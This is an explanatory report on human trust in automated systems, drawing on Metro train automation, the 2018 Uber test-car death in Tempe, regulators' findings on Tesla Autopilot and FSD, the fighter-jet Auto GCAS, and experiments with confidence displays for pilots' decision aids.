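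The commission's response to the overruns was narrower than the 2009 withdrawal. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) records that Metro introduced countermeasures on 31 December 2024 and that the commission made an unannounced visit to a training class in February to check that they were in place. In April the commission delayed the expansion to other lines because of the overruns, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), and approved it in May. Automatic trains kept running on the Red Line in the meantime. The delay was due to a specific fault and lasted weeks, whereas the general return to manual driving lasted more than fifteen years.

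Operators still control the doors, watch the track and take over in bad weather, near track workers and when trains in both directions share one track. In August 2025 a track circuit failed at Shaw-Howard University station, and trains used the other track to get past it. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) describes how inspectors then listened to an hour of radio recordings to check that staff had followed the rules for automatic operation. People remain the backup when the automation cannot be used, but the commission found in its 2025 audits that Metro had too few rail traffic controllers and no reliable radio system.

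## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

A driver who lets a car steer itself may have only a second or two to correct a mistake. The driver also lacks the fixed track and the speed-limiting protection system that an operator on the Washington Metro has.

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over, even without a warning. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving in at least some conditions, although at Level 3 a person must still take over when alerted.

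Companies that test prototypes with higher levels of automation on public roads often put an employee in the driver's seat. This test operator's task is much like that of a Level 2 car's owner. The company selects and trains its test operators, sets rules for them and can film them at work, whereas an owner gets a manual and whatever messages the car displays.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account and presents the software's records alongside video of the operator.

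| Seconds before impact | What the software made of the woman | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Looked down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looked down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car could steer around | Looked down |
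| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | An unavoidable collision; an alarm sounded | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | No change | Began to steer |

The software detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

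When the software finally recognised an emergency, it did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause to keep the car from braking violently when the system detected a hazard that was not there. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber's design therefore relied on the operator to respond to emergencies but did not alert her when one began.

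The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its safeguards working. The car missed the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research in Britain got similar results when it tested the same model on a track with a dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

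Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, with a tablet to make the recording easier. Using one employee per car allowed the company to run more cars.

### Where the operator looked

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity.

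The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. The lower figure seems cautious. The car came out of a bend 243 feet from the point of impact, and it could stop in about 73 feet under full braking. At 45 mph, that left roughly 2.6 seconds before the driver had to brake.

Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but managers seldom watched the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because they checked so rarely, they probably missed others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automatic mode and received an award for her performance in late 2017.

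The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the actions of the pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine.

The NTSB called long distraction of this kind "a typical effect of automation complacency". The case is only loosely comparable to the 1993 complacency experiment, because the experimenters assigned the competing tasks, whereas this operator chose to watch a programme. Boredom and lax supervision could explain her choice even if she had little trust in the car. Still, someone who expected the car to fail to detect a pedestrian would be very unlikely to look away for 26 seconds at a time.

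She may also have trusted the car to alert her when she needed to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, it sounded an alert that it was handing back control, and she took over within three seconds. In the crash itself, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. The Royal Majesty's officers had come to rely on an alarm in a similar way.

### The regulator's findings on Autopilot

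Owners have no manager to check their behaviour, so the car has to monitor them. Autopilot's monitoring system measured the turning force that the driver's hands applied to the steering wheel, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough* explains. A driver can apply enough force to pass such a check while looking at a phone.

The NTSB named inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, then examined 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was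 unclear.

In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
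| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Most drivers had time to act but did little. In 135 incidents with suitable records, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA noted that drivers crashed even while meeting Tesla's criteria for paying attention, and concluded that Autopilot's design before the recall was not sufficient to keep them engaged.

These figures are good evidence that the drivers in the crashes were not watching. They do not show how often Autopilot users stop watching, because a list of crashes leaves out drivers who notice a stopped lorry and brake in time. They also do not show whether Autopilot made crashes more frequent. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags fire in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

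In another 111 crashes, drivers had apparently switched off automatic steering without meaning to. Turning the wheel with enough force cancelled it but left speed control on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. These drivers may have understood fairly well what Autopilot could do, but they did not realise that it was no longer steering.

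The steering design may also have discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving. Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and switched off its steering if the driver persisted, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use in many conditions. ETSC's *US agencies investigate Tesla Autopilot and Ford Blue Cruise deaths* (2024) reports that US agencies were also investigating deaths involving Ford's system.

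In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is close to a definition of overtrust, but NHTSA inferred the drivers' expectations from the crashes and Autopilot's design. A crash may not be evidence of overtrust, because a driver who knows that Autopilot may miss a parked fire engine can still look at a phone for too long, as people do in ordinary cars.

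Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, and sent out an online update. The company accepted that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes.

### The Benavides verdict and other lawsuits

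In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a Model S on Autopilot killed a bystander. Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The verdict concerns liability for one crash and is not a general finding about Autopilot.

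McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that he had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator. Both accounts could be true, because a driver can count on a car to brake for him without realising that he is overriding it.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award or at least reduce the punitive part. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. With compensation of $43 million, that limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million.

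Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine at about 70 mph. His family alleged that the name "Autopilot" and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled buyers. In a May 2025 ruling, the judge called the name misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, but dismissed a claim of concealment. Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could hear the evidence (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

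### Open investigations in late 2026

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires the driver to supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles. By July the investigation involved nine crashes and had reached the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

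The alleged defect is that FSD may not detect when poor visibility has impaired it, and so may fail to warn the driver in time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as saying that in each additional crash it reviewed, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the allegation is correct, a driver who waits for the car's warning could be caught unprepared, as the Tempe operator was.

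NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, demands more information from Tesla. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether each of 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk implied more automation than the car had. The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the warning of impaired performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. A silent warning may annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking elsewhere will probably miss it.

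NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) seeks data for a separate investigation into alleged traffic violations by cars using FSD. According to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the agency had 58 reports, which remain allegations, when it opened the case in October 2025. They included 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Hill and Parkinson (November 2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in federal records that listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. The government had redacted parts of the records, and the fact that a system was engaged does not by itself show what caused a crash.

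In June, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB later found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

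### Watching the driver

Cameras can measure where the driver is looking, which steering sensors cannot. The Tempe car had a camera, but nobody watched its recordings in time for them to make a difference. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a system that alerted operators if they looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also restored the second employee, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The company made these changes together, so no one can tell from its later record how much the camera helped.

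The city-driving experiment by Nkusi and colleagues suggested that even real-time camera monitoring cannot show whether a driver is ready to act. US agencies have also investigated deaths involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to monitor the driver's eyes.

A monitoring system could also encourage drivers to trust the car more. If the car lets drivers look away for several seconds before it warns them, they may take the lack of a warning to mean that looking away is safe. However, the time limit is only a setting and does not depend on how soon the next hazard will appear.

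### Names and advertising

NHTSA suggested that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to overestimate what the system can do and trust it too much. It contrasted the name with other makers' terms, such as "assist" and "team". Eric Teoh tested this idea in *What's in a name?* (2019), a survey of about 2,000 US drivers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of four other systems.

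One of those four, General Motors' Super Cruise, does allow hands-free driving, so a name can also lead people to expect too little. But Teoh asked what people believed about names, and most of them had probably never used the systems, whereas an owner soon has information besides the name.

Some of the information drivers receive about these cars is contradictory. Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, reports that NHTSA asked Tesla to review its public messages because they conflicted with its manuals, which tell drivers to supervise the car. Tesla can cite those manuals in its defence, but an owner may see the company's posts more often than the manual. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a critic of Tesla's safety data, cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively.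 The ruling did not decide the cause of any crash.

In a lawsuit by buyers over its self-driving claims, Tesla argues that there is no proof that all of them saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The objection is reasonable, because a statement cannot directly raise the trust of someone who never read it. Anyone who blames a crash on advertising has to show that the driver saw the advertisement, believed it and watched the road less as a result.

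Tesla's executives have also defended FSD with safety statistics. In the letter, the senator quotes claims that a car using FSD is "10x safer" than one driven by a person and has 85% fewer crashes, and asks whether Tesla has the data to support them. Even if these averages are accurate, drivers can't use them to judge when to watch most closely, because the system could still be worse than a human driver in some conditions, such as fog.

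### What drivers are told beforehand

Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Introduction matters* (2018). They gave 40 people one of two introductions to a simulated automated car, one written to raise trust and the other to lower it. Everyone then spent 17 minutes on a motorway, with another task to do while the car drove itself. At one point they had to take over to avoid a collision.

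People who read the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust and spent less time looking at the road than the other group. They took control an average of 1.15 seconds later, and a car at 70 mph covers about 36 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the other group.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters decided who received which introduction. It does not prove that trust caused the crashes, since the introductions may also have changed what people knew about when to take over. The simulated car was at Level 3, so drivers were allowed to look away. The instructions for Level 2 cars forbid looking away, although the Autopilot crashes suggest that many drivers do it anyway.

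### What drivers learn from experience

In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System*, Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested 20 people new to an automated system. They rode in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering, sometimes in a line of closely spaced vehicles. The automation then failed, and the car closed to within 10 centimetres of the one in front unless the driver took over, which only half of them did. The others may have trusted the system too much, or they may not have recognised the smaller gap as a fault, because they had just been travelling very close to other cars under normal automatic control.

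On real roads, drivers' attention can decline over their first weeks of using automation. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, recorded 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Drivers with a Volvo system that combined steering and speed control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small. The volunteers were also driving unfamiliar cars, which may explain some of their early caution.

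Drivers who relax after weeks without trouble are responding to real evidence, but they can learn very little from it about rare failures. The Tempe operator completed 73 laps of an 11.2-mile route, or about 820 miles. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A car 10,000 times as dangerous as that would kill someone about once every 10,000 miles, and would still have a 92% chance of covering 820 miles without killing anybody.

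## An aircraft collision-avoidance system designed for pilot trust

On US fighter aircraft with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot does the flying and the automation takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This reverses the roles in a partly automated car, where the driver has to catch the automation's mistakes. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in autumn 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. The F-22 has a simpler version.

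Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot respond. A pilot may lose track of which way is up in cloud, or faint in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, ground collisions accounted for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

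The system takes control of the aircraft without requiring the pilot's approval, but pilots can switch it off beforehand. Its developers therefore needed pilots to accept it, but many pilots did not want to. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on military accidents, records "fierce resistance" from the pilot community.

### How the recovery works

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the process in five steps. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its flight path, and builds a profile of the ground the aircraft could reach. It then compares the path with the profile. If the comparison shows an imminent collision, the system flies a recovery at the last second and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. On the F-16, the recovery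 is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, the same manoeuvre pilots learn to fly themselves.

The hardest problem was deciding when the system should act. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers concluded from these tests that an automatic recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Pilots would regard an earlier recovery as a nuisance. The developers called this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget.

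Earlier systems used height above the ground as their margin, but time works better, as an invented example shows. Ignoring the height needed for the pull-up itself, a jet diving at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres a second loses only 30. A system with a fixed margin of 300 metres would suit the dive, but it would take control of the slower jet 15 seconds before it needed to, so pilots could not fly low with the system switched on.

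The 1.5 seconds also have to cover the system's errors. Suppose the map and navigation together could be wrong by 60 metres in height, and the prediction of the pull-up by 0.6 seconds. In the dive, the aircraft descends 60 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a safe recovery has to start 0.9 seconds early, which is within the 1.5 seconds allowed. In the gentle descent, the same 60 metres takes 3 seconds, which exceeds the limit. The designers would then need a more accurate map or have to accept that some recoveries will come too early or too late.

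A warning could not meet the limit. Niedober and colleagues report that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning must come more than 1.5 seconds ahead and will always seem premature. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. A Defense Department study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these accidents had not changed although the services had added numerous ground-warning systems. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further substantial reduction would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger.

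### Fewer reasons to switch it off

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the developers' three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means the system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second requires it to stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, a system with these priorities does nothing when it is uncertain whether the danger is real or whether acting would help.

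The first two requirements match the reasons pilots would most likely give for switching the system off. It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because the system prevents none while it is off. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of ground collisions and pilots left it on for 95% of their flying. It would prevent about 93% of collisions. A more cautious version that could prevent 99.5%, but annoyed pilots so much that they used it only 70% of the time, would prevent about 70%. Pilots would have to keep the second version on for nearly 94% of their flying for it to prevent as many collisions as the first.

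That calculation assumes the underlying risk of collision is the same when pilots have the system on as when they have it off. Pilots who switch it off mainly for low flying would lose more protection than calculated, which is a further reason to make it tolerable near the ground.

The F-16 also shows pilots when a recovery is approaching. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move inwards from the sides of the head-up display and meet when the system takes over. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first. But the chevrons also show how much lower the pilot can fly, and test pilots disagreed about whether they should be on by default. Most developmental test pilots wanted them off, while most operational test pilots wanted them on.

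### What test pilots thought

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. Eleven of them marked their first and latest trust in the system on a graph, against how capable they thought it was. Most began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the line where trust matches capability. Because the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves, the graph shows only how well calibrated they believed their trust to be.

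About 65% of the test pilots were comfortable with a system that did the whole job and then told them what it had done, which is surprising for people who value control so highly. Of the 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed, 80% chose the same level of automation for themselves. When asked to estimate the pilots' trust, one engineer gave separate answers for trust in the system to save the aircraft and trust in it not to interfere with the mission. A single trust rating would combine the two, although only mistrust about interference gives a pilot much reason to switch the system off.

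In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar pull-up. This supports the developers' priorities, but, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge, test pilots who had helped to develop the system were likely to approve of it.

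The interviews also revealed potential obstacles. Some pilots thought Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. The researchers also heard false rumours, including one that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, though that aircraft did not have it.

### Three years with operational pilots

The more informative study began in 2015, after the system had entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans to survey pilots and visit air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of results for F-16 pilots.

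| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain of it. They shared good and bad stories about it. Some units flew with it off or switched it off for formation flights. Trust rose considerably after the system prevented a collision early on.

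In the second year, the system's performance was the main influence on trust. Lyons identifies the rescue of a student pilot as the tipping point. In May 2016 a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a routine flight, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that the Air Force declassified and released the cockpit video. Pilots' trust rose that year even though they were becoming concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation.

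By the third year, the video was "kind of legendary" among pilots and the system was part of their training. Pilots had also been practising with a related function that lets them trigger the same kind of recovery deliberately, so more of them knew how it felt. They could predict when the nuisance problem would occur, and engineers had a fix on the way.

Only 77 pilots answered the survey in the third year, compared with 142 in the first. If pilots who disliked the system were less likely to answer, average trust could have risen without anyone changing their mind. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Lyons reports from the interviews that trust had become universal among more than 100 pilots, but the interviews also depended on who agreed to talk.

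### How many pilots it has saved

In the latest dated official count, from April 2022, the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count of F-16 pilots saved. Its *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, an undated page that carries news from March 2026, lists 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Adding the three F-22 pilots makes 16. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists only 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

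The totals differ partly because counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one, based on a separate Defense Department analysis.

The case that both accept happened in Alaska in June 2020. A disoriented pilot was upside down and descending at about 600 mph when the system took over, and the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. In a disputed case from 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered by hand. The jet was then 1,540 feet above the sea and falling at 9,400 feet a minute. That left just under ten seconds before impact, so the pilot might have noticed in time without the alert.

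The F-22 cases also provide little evidence about the design described above, because on that aircraft the pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude and the system does not adjust it to the terrain.

A fall in crashes would be better evidence than a list of saves, because it does not require anyone to judge each near miss. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS have had no controlled flights into terrain since the system was introduced. This is impressive given how many pilots died that way before, although a proper comparison would need the hours flown and the number of crashes expected in that time. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents is based on the past accidents it was designed to prevent, not on its success rate in service.

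### Why trust rose

The 1.5-second limit and the three priorities were already in place in the first year of the field study, when trust was moderate at best, so the design alone cannot explain why trust later rose. It was probably necessary for that rise, because a system that kept interrupting pilots would have produced more bad stories than good ones. But no comparable group of pilots flew with a more intrusive version, so the study cannot show how much the design contributed.

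Demonstrated saves are a better explanation for the rise, and the one pilots gave. But over the same three years, pilots also received more training, and the share who had experienced an activation more than tripled. Any of these changes could have raised trust.

Publicity probably helped too. The Air Force had a good reason to release the student's video and little reason to publicise an unwanted pull-up. Lachance, writing for the Air Force, said researchers hoped for more articles about saves as they worked to improve trust, so some of the people measuring trust were also trying to increase it. Lyons worked for AFRL, which had helped develop the system, and Mark Skoog co-wrote both the test-pilot studies and the developers' 2011 paper.

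The pilots may have been right to trust the system even though its publicity was selective. They also heard about it from one another, and by the third year a third of them had experienced it in flight. But a video of a rescue shows only that the system can work, not how often it fails or interferes. Lyons told Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, that it "does not interfere very often", which does not specify the rate.

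The most useful missing figures are how often pilots switched the system off each year and how many unwanted recoveries they had per thousand flying hours. The switch-off figures would show whether higher trust led to more reliance, and the rate of unwanted recoveries would show whether that trust was justified. The US Navy could collect both from the start, since it is about to install Auto GCAS on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18G jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

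### What a wrong decision could cost

An unwanted recovery could be dangerous. A sudden 5 g pull-up could spoil an attack or, in close formation, cause a collision with another aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project also warns that repeated unwanted recoveries could distract or disorient the pilot. If the system misses a needed recovery, an unconscious pilot may die, but that pilot would also have died without the system.

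The exception is a pilot who takes more risks because the system is there. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. If the system prevents 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. However, pilots who deliberately fly closer to the ground may create situations that the system handles less well than the accidents it was designed to prevent.

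### From rare rescues to continuous control

Auto GCAS makes few of the demands that caused trouble in the earlier cases. Pilots do not have to monitor it for hours or take over when it fails, and they keep their skills because they still fly by hand. High trust in the system is therefore much less dangerous than it was on the Royal Majesty or in the Uber test car, as long as pilots fly as carefully as before.

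The monitoring problem returns when a system flies continuously. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers fighters in which an autopilot manoeuvres the jet while the pilot handles other combat tasks. The pilot must divide attention between the autopilot and those tasks, and experience with Auto GCAS offers little guidance on how to do so. Wang (2025) studied trust over more than 200 hours of test flights in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Because the flights took place under normal conditions, the study shows more about how trust develops than about whether a trusting pilot would notice a failure.

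The method Auto GCAS's developers used to choose its activation threshold could be useful in other systems. They measured how late pilots themselves would act, then calculated in each situation how long the system could wait and still clear the ground. The one-second pause in Uber's test car had a similar purpose, but its length was fixed, whether or not the car would still have time to stop afterwards. A car would need its own tests, because a driver's tolerance for sudden braking may be quite different and other road users, unlike a hillside, can move.

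## Displays and training that help operators judge a system

Auto GCAS seldom acts and leaves pilots no time to reconsider, so they do not have to judge each of its decisions. With most automated advice, however, operators must decide each time whether to follow it. Designers can help by displaying how likely the advice is to be right or how the system arrived at it, and trainers can let operators practise with a system that sometimes fails. In experiments, these measures have reduced some errors but had little effect on others.

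### Advice for pilots in icing conditions

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots have trouble sensing the change. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) pointed out that the sensors then in use mainly detected ice, so pilots had no processed information about how much performance the aircraft had lost. Confusing wing ice with tailplane ice is dangerous because the two can require opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a stalled wing by lowering the nose, but usually has to pull back on the controls if the tailplane stalls.

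If a computer makes the diagnosis, operators can do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them how to respond to it. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did particularly large harm when the display gave commands. A command may be harder to question because it does not include the diagnosis behind it.

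McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use an icing aid better if they could see its confidence, an estimate of how likely it was to perform its task correctly at that moment. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

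An invented example shows why it is more useful for a pilot to know an aid's current confidence than its overall reliability. Suppose the aid is right in 70 of 100 icing encounters and a pilot working alone is right in 60. A pilot who knows only these totals should follow the aid every time. Now suppose a display shows the aid's confidence in each encounter, and the aid is right in 45 of the 50 high-confidence encounters and 25 of the 50 low-confidence ones. A pilot who follows the aid when its confidence is high and relies on their own judgement when it is low will be right 75 times.

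McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working. The reversals suggest that these pilots kept judging the situation after they had acted. The experimenters decided who saw which information, so the difference is good evidence that the display helped.

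The display also had a drawback. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. Low confidence is a reason to reject advice only if the pilot is likely to do better alone. If the aid in the example were right in 35 of its 50 low-confidence cases, rejecting its advice in all 50 would result in five fewer correct decisions.

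Confidence displays also depend on the system detecting its own problems. A display based on the Royal Majesty autopilot's calculations would probably have looked reassuring until the ship ran aground.

### Confidence displays in other tasks

Tatasciore and colleagues found that showing people how confident an automated aid was in its advice made no detectable difference, on average, to their accuracy, speed, workload or trust. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time.

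The students did use it, as the results for the group that saw it show.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.5 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

When the aid's confidence was high, students accepted more of its advice, both good and bad. They found cases more work when its confidence was lower.

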